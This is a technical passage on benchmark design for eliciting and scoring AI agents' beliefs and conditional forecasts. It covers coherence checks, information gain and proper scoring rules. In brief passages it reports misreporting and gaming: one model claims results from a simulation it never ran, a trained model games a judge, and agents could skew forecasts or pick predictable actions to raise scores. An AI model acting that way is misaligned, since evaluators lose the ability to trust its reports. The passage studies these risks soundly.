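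Calculating the posterior more carefully wouldn't resolve this. The answer key is based on who was in the room and treats the greeting as irrelevant, while the model treats the greeting as evidence of whom Collin thinks he is talking to. Each answer follows from its own assumptions. A commenter on Frei's results argued that some apparent failures may be of this kind, and that a benchmark might have to establish how a system interprets the conversation before judging whether its answers are consistent with that interpretation. Frei agreed that the item allows competing explanations and suggested evaluating the reasoning as well as the answer.

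That would save the reply about Collin from being marked wrong, but it would bring back the problem of interpreting free text. When STOCKTAKE had two graders do this, they produced identical lists less than half the time. A model can also write a plausible defence of a bad answer, and a lenient grader might accept it. One disputed item is little evidence of how much of the 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and humans comes from faulty keys. For this item, the benchmark could state the assumption in the question by asking what Collin would believe if he mistook Nina for Elena, and what he would believe if he recognised her. The model's answers would probably match the key in both cases.

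## Requiring predictions of what will be observed under each hypothesis

Forecasts of observations avoid many of these disputes because anyone can check them against the next observation, such as whether an email arrived. A benchmark can therefore score these forecasts without knowing the hidden state or computing a reference posterior, even when the agent runs a real business.

The agent's beliefs and its hypothesis-conditional predictions together fix its overall forecast:

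$$P(o\mid a)=\sum_h b(h)\,P(o\mid h,a)$$

Here *b*(*h*) is the probability the agent gives to hypothesis *h*, and *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*) is the probability it gives to observation *o* after action *a* if *h* is true. This sum gave the 0.645 chance of a reply from the late supplier.

### One forecast, two models

Very different beliefs and predictions can produce the same sum. Suppose two agents in the two-door game forecast whether the next report will place the tiger on the left.

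| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the tiger is on the left | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a "left" report if it is | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a "left" report if it is on the right | 0.15 | 0.708 |
| **Overall chance of a "left" report** | **0.829** | **0.829** |
| Belief in "left" after a "left" report | 0.995 | 0.573 |
| Belief in "left" after a "right" report | 0.851 | 0.146 |

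Agent A has the correct model of the reports. Agent B thinks that most sounds seem to come from the left wherever the tiger is, so it learns little from a "left" report. Their overall forecasts are equal now and stay close after the next report. If that report is "left", A gives a probability of 0.846 that the following one will also be "left", and B gives 0.847. If it is "right", A gives a probability of 0.746 that the following one will be "left", and B gives 0.743. A benchmark that scored only overall forecasts would need a great many games to distinguish the two agents.

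Their actions do differ, because A would open the right-hand door and B would leave. But the action score would not show whether B had misjudged the tiger or its own hearing. If the benchmark asks for a forecast under each hypothesis, B has to write down 0.708. The simulator can put the tiger on the right and produce a few hundred reports, about 15 per cent of which will be "left".

Checking an agent's predictions under every hypothesis requires a simulator that can be run with each hypothesis true in turn. In a real run, only one hypothesis is true, so the next observation tests only the prediction made under that hypothesis, and only if someone knows which one it is.

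### Checking an agent against its own figures

Even without a simulator, a benchmark can check whether the agent's figures fit together. By Bayes' rule, its stated beliefs and conditional predictions fix how the odds between any two hypotheses should change after it observes *o*:

$$\frac{b'(h_1)}{b'(h_2)}=\frac{b(h_1)}{b(h_2)}\times\frac{P(o\mid h_1,a)}{P(o\mid h_2,a)}$$

Here *b*′ is the updated belief. An agent that assigned silence a probability of 0.95 if the supplier has closed and 0.10 if it is behind schedule should multiply the odds of closure by 9.5 after observing silence. If the agent raises its probability of closure from 0.30 to only 0.60, it has multiplied the odds by 3.5. On a log scale, that is a little over half the update its own forecasts imply. A scorer can find this error without knowing what happened to the supplier.

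This form of the rule assumes that the truth of the hypothesis doesn't change between the two reports. If the hidden state can change, the agent must use the full rule for belief states, which *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also sets out. For example, if a struggling supplier has a 5 per cent chance of closing overnight, the correct belief after a night of silence is 0.83 instead of 0.80. Other emails the agent read that morning may also have affected its belief. A benchmark should therefore ask about facts that don't change during the step, or ask the agent how likely a change is, and it should take the second report before any other news arrives.

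*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the change in a model's log odds with the change implied by the model's own predictions. The study used language models of up to 14 billion parameters that had no training as assistants, and read the probabilities directly from their output. Every model updated too little on average. For ten models, the slope of actual against implied change was between 0.30 and 0.48, while a perfect Bayesian's slope would be 1. The paper's main measure was the correlation between the two changes, which reached 0.74. A correlation alone would be a poor score for a benchmark, because a model that always updated half as far as it should would get a perfect 1.

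An agent's forecasts can also be checked against each other before anything has happened, because the overall probability of an event should equal the sum of its probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current models for the overall probability of an event, the probability of each hypothesis, and the probability of the event under each hypothesis, each in a separate conversation. In one item, three sources of unknown reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. One source is a newspaper, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

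GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave direct answers within 2 percentage points of the sum of their parts on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro stayed inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions. Inconsistency was also a useful warning of error, since each model's direct answers that disagreed most with the parts were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those that agreed with them. Some of this link is unavoidable, because when two routes to the same number disagree, at least one must be wrong. The check doesn't show which. The wrong one was usually the direct answer for Gemini and the sum for Haiku and DeepSeek.

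Breaking a forecast into hypotheses didn't make it more accurate either. Across the seven models, the forecast summed across hypotheses was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases. The reason to ask for the parts is to find out where a forecast comes from.

The check is easier to pass when the agent can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models related questions about future events. When each question had its own conversation, the answers usually broke a basic rule of probability in more than half of cases. When the questions shared a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. An agent that can see its earlier figures can make later ones match them, so a check within one conversation partly tests arithmetic.

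Strong agents can do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule. In a game of Twenty Questions, Filbry and colleagues compared each model's beliefs about a hidden animal with the beliefs its own answers implied. Models that replied without reasoning soon drifted far from the implied beliefs, while Gemma-4-31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In another test, the models had to identify an invented protein from measurements. The hard version had no exact formula for the correct beliefs. Without Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but reported results from one it had never run. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct beliefs. A modern agent with a code tool could therefore pass a coherence check at every step by applying Bayes' rule to whatever numbers it had written down.

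Those numbers can still be wrong. Suppose an agent reverses its predictions about suppliers, expecting closed ones to reply with probability 0.9 and delayed ones with probability 0.05. After a silent night, it lowers its probability of closure from 0.30 to 0.04. This update follows from its predictions, so the agent passes the check even though it has become nearly certain, wrongly, that the supplier is delayed. The agents that misjudged the accuracy of the tiger reports would pass too.

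An agent's incoherent belief may even be more accurate than the one its own probabilities imply. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models often did better on a task when they updated by a learned rule of thumb than when an exact calculation combined their own probabilities, and concluded that those probabilities are inaccurate. In the tiger game, an agent might say that reports are 95 per cent accurate but, after one report, raise its confidence from 0.5 to only 0.86. Its stated accuracy implies 0.95, but reports are actually 85 per cent accurate, so the correct answer is 0.85. A benchmark that penalised incoherence would push this agent toward the less accurate belief, which is a good reason to publish the coherence check as a diagnostic and keep it out of the ranking.

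A related check needs only a series of the agent's beliefs. A rational agent doesn't expect new evidence to raise or lower its belief on average. With the late-delivery figures, a reply has a 0.645 chance and would lower the probability of closure to 0.023, while silence has a 0.355 chance and would raise it to 0.803. The weighted average is 0.30, the agent's current belief. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, applied this check to five leading models that chose laboratory experiments from recorded data. Another model extracted their beliefs from their written reasoning. All five overreacted to new results, the opposite of what Imran and colleagues found in smaller models.

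Measurement error can produce the same pattern. If the extracted belief happens to be too high at one step, it will probably be lower at the next, which looks like a change in the agent's belief. Akke and colleagues corrected for this. A coherent agent with a wrong model can also fail the test because observations arrive at rates it didn't expect. A failure may therefore come from bad predictions or bad updating.

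### Which action would tell the hypotheses apart

Conditional predictions also show what an agent could do to settle a question. The more the rival predictions for an action differ, the more its result will reveal. The standard measure is the expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits to Lindley (1956):

$$\text{gain}(a)=H(b)-\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,H(b_o),\qquad H(b)=-\sum_h b(h)\log_2 b(h)$$

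*H* is the entropy of a belief, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when it is split evenly between two hypotheses. *b*ₒ is the belief the agent would hold after seeing *o*. For the late delivery, the agent starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty and could do any of three things:

| Action | Observation | Chance if behind schedule | Chance if closed | Expected gain (bits) |
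|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the supplier | A reply by morning | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Look up the parcel | It has moved | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Check the bank | The payment has cleared | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

A benchmark could calculate the last column from the agent's own report and use it to check whether the agent chose well. This would have been useful in the laboratory study, where the models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning but mostly proposed experiments close to ones they had already seen. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses the same calculation to choose which questions an agent asks, and reports large improvements over earlier methods.

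However, the most informative action isn't always the best one. If the agent will place a replacement order whatever the supplier says, the email yields 0.52 bits of information but has no value for the decision. A benchmark should compare information gain with the action taken only where the answer could change a decision and asking has little downside.

The bank balance in the table doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses because both predict the same balance. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for every action the agent could take, no evidence it gathers can change their relative odds. *Tycho* (2026), which describes an agent for the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, calls two hypotheses benchmark-equivalent if every strategy would have the same available actions, results and number of scored moves under both. An agent loses nothing by not deciding between such hypotheses, and a benchmark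 shouldn't deduct marks for it.

Hypotheses that agree on everything observed so far can still disagree about actions the agent hasn't tried. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two models of the world that fit the same observations perfectly but recommend different decisions once somebody intervenes. Similarly, if the agent refills the machine only on Fridays, it can't tell from sales whether customers come for fresh stock or because it is Friday. Asking what each hypothesis predicts for an untried action would reveal the disagreement without making the agent take that action.

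### Forecasts that a computer can check

Coding is a convenient setting for requiring forecasts because running a test gives a clear answer. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to write a short belief block before each action. The block contains a one-sentence summary of what works and what is broken, a forecast, and the word TRUST or ABSTAIN. The forecast has one field for whether the check run by the action will pass, fail or give no result, and another for whether the command will finish without an error. A fixed program reads the actual outcome from the computer's response.

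The training rewards a correct forecast marked TRUST and penalises a wrong one, while ABSTAIN carries a small fixed penalty. Ge and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong forecast so that TRUST has a positive expected reward only if the forecast is likely enough to be right. With a threshold of 75 per cent, for example, that penalty would be three times the reward for a correct forecast.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, a 32-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 57.2 per cent of the tasks. An agent with matching training but no belief block solved 51.0 per cent, and one with the block but without the step-by-step rewards solved 54.2 per cent. During training, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44 to 69 per cent. Some of that rise may only reflect better repairs, since "pass" becomes a safer guess as more tests pass. The comparison also lacks a control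 trained on mismatched outcomes. In the household experiments of Che and colleagues, such a control produced most of the benefit.

The forecasts also helped the agent choose actions. When it abstained or predicted a failure, it wrote three alternatives and carried out the one with the best forecast. This raised the success rate from 46.2 to 48.6 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter agent and from 57.2 to 57.8 per cent for the larger one.

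ANTE has some gaps as a model for a benchmark. Nothing checks the summary, which is the only part that describes the hidden state. A step that only edits a file has no test result to forecast, so the agent has some control over when its forecasts are scored. The agent also makes one forecast per action, rather than one for each possible cause of the fault. Suppose a test fails either because the date parser is faulty or because another function sends it the wrong format. A hypothesis-conditional report would predict that rewriting the parser will make the test pass in the first case but not in the second. If the test still failed, the result would then be evidence about where the fault lies, whereas ANTE would use it only to score the forecast as right or wrong.

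### Running the world both ways

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) scores predictions about worlds that would normally never exist. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build rival civilisations. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts, for example, how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. For a conditional question, the benchmark copies the saved game, changes one thing, and plays both versions to the end. It then checks the forecasts for each version against what happened in that version.

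In two pilot studies, which Lee and colleagues describe as demonstrations, the change was to make a civilisation a republic or to give it 500 extra gold. Nine models all showed a positive average benefit on their measure, between 0.01 and 0.06. Lee and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its average squared error stayed almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169, whereas the real condition raised it to 0.360. This suggests that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not merely to the word "if", but the larger error does not show that it responded well.

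A prediction can depend on whether an event was observed or imposed. Learning that a civilisation has become a republic suggests that it had already made certain discoveries and was probably doing well, but editing the saved game to make it a republic is no evidence of either. Similarly, a supplier's closure may be a sign of weak demand everywhere, unless the supplier was closed by an edit to the simulator. A benchmark that scores predictions by editing the world must therefore disclose the edit in the question. Models can still confuse imposed events with observed ones. One of Potash's items asked how a battery would do if a technician charged it slowly regardless of where it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67 per cent, which was the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The correct answer was 60.5 per cent.

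For a hidden hypothesis, the edited world must also match everything the agent has seen so far. This is easy in STOCKTAKE because the canal doesn't affect the other five processes, so the designer can run the same week once with a real closure and once with a false alarm. If every process affected the others, the designer would have to find many possible pasts that fit the agent's observations. Running each of them forward several times would give a frequency to score the agent's forecast against, instead of a single result that could be due to luck. Lee and colleagues propose such repeated runs, though from a single starting point.

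### Few benchmarks ask for the whole report

Very few benchmarks seem to ask an acting agent for both its probabilities and a forecast under each rival hypothesis, although several systems implement parts of this approach.

In *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a forecaster estimates an agent's chance of answering a question correctly if it answers now and if it searches further. The benchmark then runs both choices from the same saved point. These predictions are conditional on the agent's actions rather than on hypotheses about the world. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* comes closer to requiring predictions under each hypothesis. It calculates how likely the opponent's next move would be for each card the opponent might hold, and checks whether the player's beliefs change accordingly. But the opponent's model supplies those probabilities, so the player never has to predict anything.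 Deb and Krishnan grade weekly beliefs without asking what the agent expects to see if those beliefs are true.

The games in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) are especially suitable because each environment stores the starting probabilities and the chance of every observation. A benchmark with that information could score every conditional prediction immediately, including those for false hypotheses.

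### Who writes the list of hypotheses

A designer who wants the full report must first decide where the hypotheses come from. A supplied list, like BeliefTrack's, makes scoring easy but gives away part of the answer. It gives away less if every episode uses the same list, whether or not any of the listed problems occur. In STOCKTAKE, for example, an agent learns little from being told each week that the canal might be shut.

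In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the agent forms its own hypotheses when something surprises it. Each has the form "under condition *C*, action *A* will produce observation *Y*", so it includes a forecast. If a chemical breaks down on heating, the agent may suspect the temperature, the length of heating or the vessel, and it can keep all three hypotheses until an experiment distinguishes between them. Before running the experiment, it specifies which results would count for and against a hypothesis. The result can also be inconclusive, for instance if the required condition never arose. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 42.5 per cent of household tasks in ALFWorld without learned rules and 66.4 per cent with the complete system.

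This avoids the leak but makes agents hard to compare, because each answers different questions. A benchmark could combine the approaches by recording the agent's own hypotheses before asking it for predictions from a standard list. To stop the list from helping the agent, the benchmark could put the second request to a copy of the agent, as in MafiaScope.

Any list of hypotheses will miss something, so the report needs a line for "something else". Without one, the probabilities must add up to 1 over the named hypotheses, and an agent that suspects they are all wrong has no way to say so. Suppose it gives 0.65 to a delay, 0.25 to closure and 0.10 to something else. An email then arrives from an unknown firm that claims to own the supplier. If the agent gives that email a probability of 0.001 under a delay, 0.01 under closure and 0.05 under something else, the probability of something else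 rises from 0.10 to 0.61, so the agent evidently needs a new hypothesis.

The 0.05 is the weak point, because "something else" has no content and so makes no definite predictions. A benchmark could accept a rough figure for it and leave that figure out of the forecast score. The designer must also decide how to continue the coherence check when the agent names a new hypothesis. A reasonable rule is to take the new hypothesis's probability from "something else" and keep the odds between the other named hypotheses unchanged.

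### How far ahead, and in how much detail

Forecasts of the next observation can be checked quickly, but many of those observations have little to do with the decision. More distant events often matter more but are harder to predict. In the Freeciv games, the average error on numerical questions, scaled to a common range, rose from 0.134 at 30 turns ahead to 0.639 at 210 turns ahead.

A longer forecast horizon also gives the agent more time to influence the outcome. Whether the machine runs out of cans next month depends partly on what the agent orders in the meantime, so it can make a forecast of a shortage come true by ordering too little. To prevent this, the benchmark can ask for a forecast under a stated plan, such as "if you place no further orders", and run that plan in a copy of the simulation. The best horizon is usually the one the decision sets, such as the day the shelves would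 run empty.

The wording of the outcome matters as much as its date. The agent gave a reply a 5 per cent chance under closure because a closed supplier might still send an automatic one. If the question were whether a person will reply, the chance would be close to zero, and a reply from a person would almost rule out closure. Too much detail is also a problem, because no agent can predict the exact text of an email and a grader would have to judge what counts as close.

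More detailed predictions also take more work. With four hypotheses, three possible actions and one yes-or-no outcome for each action, the agent has to write 12 conditional predictions besides its beliefs. A much simpler format can still be useful. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that researches questions about future events and records one overall probability, a list of evidence for and against, and its open questions. Removing this record lowered the agent's forecasting score from 69.4 to 66.4, on a scale where always answering "50 per cent" scores 50. A single probability can't support a coherence check or reveal a model like Agent B's, so a benchmark might ask for it routinely and request the full set of predictions only where two hypotheses call for different actions.

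## Scoring forecasts so that honest ones pay

The benchmark needs a rule that turns an agent's stated probability and the outcome into a score. The most obvious rule, which sets the score equal to the probability the agent gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Suppose the agent in the two-door game has heard two reports that agree and must state the probability that a third will agree with them. The correct answer is 0.829. An agent that believes this and says so expects a score of 0.829² + 0.171², or 0.716, but it would expect 0.829 if it answered 1.

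A scoring rule is proper if no other report gives an agent a better expected score than the probabilities it actually believes. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) gives this definition and shows how to build every rule that meets it. The log score and the Brier score are two widely used examples.

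### The log and Brier scores

Let *q* be the stated probability of an event. The log score is ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, and higher is better. The Brier score is the squared error, (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, and lower is better.

If the true probability is *p*, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The agent's answer affects only the last term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For the log score, the expected value is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). It rises as *q* approaches *p* from either side, and an answer other than *p* costs the agent, on average,

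$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The unit of this loss is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. In the two-door game, the three agents that earned identical action scores now get different results:

| Accuracy the agent assumes | Its forecast of a third agreeing report | Average log-score loss (nats) | Average Brier loss | Forecasts needed for 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
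| 0.80 | 0.765 | 0.012 | 0.004 | about 240 |
| 0.85 (true) | 0.829 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.95 | 0.948 | 0.091 | 0.014 | about 33 |

All three agents think a third agreeing report is more likely than not, so a simpler measure, such as the number of correct yes-or-no predictions, would score them equally. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns against accuracy as a main measure for this reason. It also shows that calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, can penalise a better forecaster. If 100 cardinals could become pope, someone who gives each a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, looks worse calibrated, because one in five of those forecasts came true rather than one in ten.

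### How many forecasts it takes

The last column of the table is 3 divided by the average loss. Three nats of evidence correspond to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the correct forecasts. This question can be asked only in the 74.5 per cent of games where the first two reports agree, so it would take about 320 games to get that much evidence against the agent that assumes 0.80, and about 44 against the agent that assumes 0.95.

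Those are averages, and individual series vary a lot. After 240 forecasts, the agent that assumes 0.80 would still be ahead of the correct agent by luck about one time in ten. After 33 forecasts, the agent that assumes 0.95 would be ahead about one time in six.

One run of a benchmark therefore gives little evidence about small errors. If an agent made one forecast in each of STOCKTAKE's 26 weeks, and its errors were as large as those of the agent that assumes 0.80, a run would produce an average of 0.32 nats, or odds of less than 1.4 to 1. Fifty runs would be ample if the forecasts were independent, but an agent that misjudges how long the canal stays shut will make much the same error every week of that closure, so those weeks count for little more than one forecast. For small errors, halving the error roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it.

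The choice of question can matter more than the number of forecasts. If the question were about the third report after two *conflicting* ones, every agent would answer 0.5 whatever accuracy it assumed, and more forecasts would not help tell the agents apart. A designer can look for questions on which plausible wrong models give different answers from the right one. If the simulator can calculate the 0.829, the benchmark can compare the agent's answer with it directly and detect the error after one question.

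### Choosing between proper rules

Every proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best expected score, but two proper rules can rank the same pair of wrong forecasts differently, as *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) points out. Suppose a supplier has a 5 per cent chance of closing this month, and one agent forecasts zero while another forecasts 20 per cent. The first agent has the better expected Brier score, 0.05 against 0.07, where lower is better. The log score ranks the second agent higher, because the first scores minus infinity as soon as one such supplier closes.

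The right scoring rule depends on what the forecast is for. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) sets out the result that every proper scoring rule equals the payoff from acting on the forecast in some decision problem, and that every decision problem gives a proper rule. For example, the payoff in the two-door game is a proper score for the agent's confidence, but it isn't strictly proper, because all confidence levels above 0.9 lead to the same action. Nayebi's evenly spaced lotteries amount to the Brier score. The log score corresponds to bets with many more thresholds near 0 and 1.

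The Brier score also gives little credit for skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about events that happen 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the tosses averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves on the tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10, a clearly better score, since lower is better. Under the log score the two would be nearly level, with average losses of 0.35 and 0.34, if the second forecaster made calibrated forecasts of 18 or 82 per cent on the tosses.

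Supplier closures and canal blockages are rare and expensive, so a business benchmark has good reason to prefer the log score. It should probably treat any answer below 1 per cent as 1 per cent, so that one careless forecast of zero can't decide the ranking. The score remains proper after this change, but not strictly proper for very small probabilities.

### Grading observations that are text

All of this assumes that the benchmark knows whether the event happened. Many of an agent's observations are text, and someone or something has to judge whether the text matches the prediction. Suppose a supplier writes, "We have shipped your order." There are three common ways to grade a predicted email against it:

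| Grader | Method | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Gives credit only if the text or its fields are identical | "Your parcel is on its way" gets nothing |
| Embedding similarity | Turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compares the lists | "We have not shipped your order" may score well |
| Model as judge | Asks a language model how good the prediction was | Vague or confident prose may impress the judge |

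Exact match works well when observations are short and formulaic. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues report that models trained on the household and science simulations predict the next state exactly about 99 per cent of the time, but do markedly worse in a simulated web shop. A low score there could mean that the model predicted the wrong state, or just that it worded the right one differently.

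Embedding similarity tolerates rewording, and it is the basis for the kind of training reward that Che and colleagues audited. But a small difference in wording can reverse the meaning, and a long list of irrelevant objects can dominate the comparison.

A judge should catch the missing "not", but *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found that a 235-billion-parameter judge gave high marks to predictions by a 7-billion-parameter model that showed no real grasp of the environment. The smaller model was being trained on those marks, so it could learn which predictions scored well. An agent that takes a benchmark once has less opportunity to learn this, but developers who tune their agents to the benchmark have just as much.

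None of the three graders can reward honest uncertainty when the agent submits a single text. An agent that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a shipping notice and a 40 per cent chance of an apology has to write one or the other, and gets the same mark as an agent that wrote the same text and was certain of it. A better question is "What is the probability that the supplier will confirm shipment by tomorrow?" A model can then read the email and record yes or no, and a formula can score the forecast.

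The model that reads the email shouldn't see the forecast. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies systems in which a language model both reads paid advice and decides whether it was good, and concludes that advisers must not influence the labels used to pay them. Let *ε* be the most by which a report can change the probability of any set of labels, and *L* the most by which the label can change the payment. The advantage of honesty then shrinks by at most 2*Lε*. Half of this comes from the adviser's ability to influence the label, and half from the incentive to tailor reports to the evaluator's bias.

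In the two-door game this limit is very tight. With the Brier score, *L* is at most 1, and answering 0.829 instead of 0.765 gains the agent only 0.004 on average. If the wording of its report could shift the verdict by just 0.2 percentage points, that could cancel the gain in the worst case. Della Penna adds that when there are many possible labels, testing a judge from the outside can't establish that its leakage is this small. Keeping the forecast out of the judge's input removes the problem.

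An independent reader will still make mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5 per cent for one automated system that decides how questions turned out. A proper rule rewards honest forecasts of the recorded answer, which may be wrong. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, an agent that is certain of an event should say 0.95. Paleka and colleagues calculate that, at that error rate and with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who only cuts off extreme answers gets the best log score by keeping forecasts between 9 and 91 per cent. A benchmark that records outcomes from the simulator's own data avoids these errors.

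### Forecasts about actions the agent did not take

A real run reveals only the outcome of the action the agent chose. If the agent predicts the results of emailing a supplier, looking up the parcel and checking the bank, and then sends the email, the benchmark can't score the other two forecasts, so the agent could have written anything for those two without affecting its score.

This is more serious when someone uses the forecasts to choose the action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example by Othman and Sandholm, who first studied the problem. A decision maker wants to maximise the chance of a good outcome, which is 50 per cent with the first action and 25 per cent with the second. If an expert reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expert's expected log score is −0.69. If the expert instead claims that the first action has only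 a 20 per cent chance, the decision maker takes the second. The false forecast is then never scored, and the honest forecast for the second action gives the expert a better expected score of −0.56.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, developed a general model of this situation. The expert reports a table *Q* with the probability of each outcome *o* after each action *i*, while the true beliefs are *P*. A decision rule fixed in advance then selects action *i* with probability *Dᵢ*(*Q*). The expert receives a score *S* that depends on the report, the selected action and the outcome. The expected score is

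$$V(Q,P)=\sum_i D_i(Q)\sum_o P_{i,o}\,S_{i,o}(Q)$$

The score is proper for the decision rule if reporting *P* maximises *V*. One way to achieve this is to divide an ordinary proper score for the selected action by the probability of selecting that action. The *Dᵢ* in the formula then cancels, and the expected score becomes the sum of the ordinary scores for all the actions, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice. Frongillo and Kash's general formula for this setting contains the same division.

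The division is impossible if an action has no chance of being chosen. So, as Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues explain, honesty is strictly best only if the decision maker chooses at random, with some chance of taking every action, including the terrible ones. If the benchmark made the agent in the two-door game open the wrong-looking door in 1 per cent of the games where it would have opened the other, the average score would fall from 4.72 to 3.95. The scores for forecasts about that door would also be very noisy, since each forecast that could be checked would count a hundred times. Hudson adds that human decision makers often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, even occasionally.

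A simulated benchmark can do much better by saving the state of the simulation, running each action in its own copy, and scoring every forecast with an ordinary proper rule. If running every action takes too much compute, it can run one chosen at random. Because that action runs in a copy, finding the tiger doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and each action can have an equal chance of being chosen so that no forecast gets an enormous weight. The copies must start from the same hidden state as the main run, and the agent mustn't see their results, because they would reveal information it hadn't given up any reward to get.

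A benchmark that runs real businesses can't be copied. For such cases, Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters with the same information and scoring each by how much it beats the others. If all of them benefit equally from a predictable outcome, none gains by steering toward it. The main theorem shows that in equilibrium the decision maker gets the best action and honest forecasts for it, although the forecasters have only a weak incentive to be accurate about other actions. Two agents that have each run their own business for months have different information, so a benchmark would have to give both forecasters the same record. A simpler solution is to score only forecasts for the action taken, or for events that don't depend on the agent.

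### The temptation to be predictable

In most benchmarks the agent makes its own decisions, so it doesn't need to give false forecasts to get the action it wants. But a combined score *A* + *λF* can reward it for choosing a worse action with a more predictable outcome, because even a perfect forecaster gets a better expected score when the outcome is nearly certain than when it is very uncertain.

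Suppose an agent can buy from either of two suppliers. The first offers an expected profit of $100 and delivers on time half the time. The second offers $95 and delivers on time 95 per cent of the time. The benchmark asks for the probability that the order will arrive on time. An honest forecast loses 0.69 nats on average with the first supplier and 0.20 with the second. If *λ* is more than about $10 per nat, the agent maximises its total score by choosing the second supplier and giving up $5 in expected profit, even though its forecasts would be honest with either supplier.

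This can happen without the agent planning it. Hudson points out that selection among models can favour those that make their surroundings predictable, and that a model trained on past data may later be able to influence what it predicts. In a benchmark, developers would do the selecting by keeping whichever version of an agent has the highest combined score.

The hidden events in STOCKTAKE follow what Deb and Krishnan call a fixed, action-independent tape, so the agent can't raise its forecast score by placing orders that make the canal more predictable. It can still raise the score by buying information about the canal. In the first week of trouble, when the correct probability of a real closure is 0.71, an honest forecast loses an average of 0.60 nats, and the agent could remove that loss with the $30 briefing. With *λ* above about $50 per nat, the briefing would be worth buying for the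 forecast score alone, even if it couldn't change any order.

Scoring the agent against the reference posterior deals with both cases, because a correct forecast receives no penalty, whether the event is a coin toss or a near certainty. A weaker agent could still gain by staying in situations it understands, where its errors would be smaller. Publishing the two scores separately removes the incentive to give up profit for predictability, as long as readers don't add them together.

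Lying becomes a problem again if the forecaster cares about a decision that someone else makes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision, so that the payment and the interest together form a proper score, but the mayor has to know how large that interest is. A benchmark that gave agents marks for acting in line with their forecasts could create a similar conflict, because an agent could adjust its forecasts to justify the action it wanted to take.

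### Hedging

Economists who pay people for both their decisions and their stated beliefs have worried about another distortion, which is that a person who dislikes risk can use one payment to insure the other. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, looked for this in a two-player game. If the first player declines to cooperate, both earn 10. If the first cooperates, the second can cooperate too, so that both earn 14, or take 17 and leave the first with 7. Each subject also guessed how many of the nine others in the room would cooperate as second player, and earned up to 15 for accuracy.

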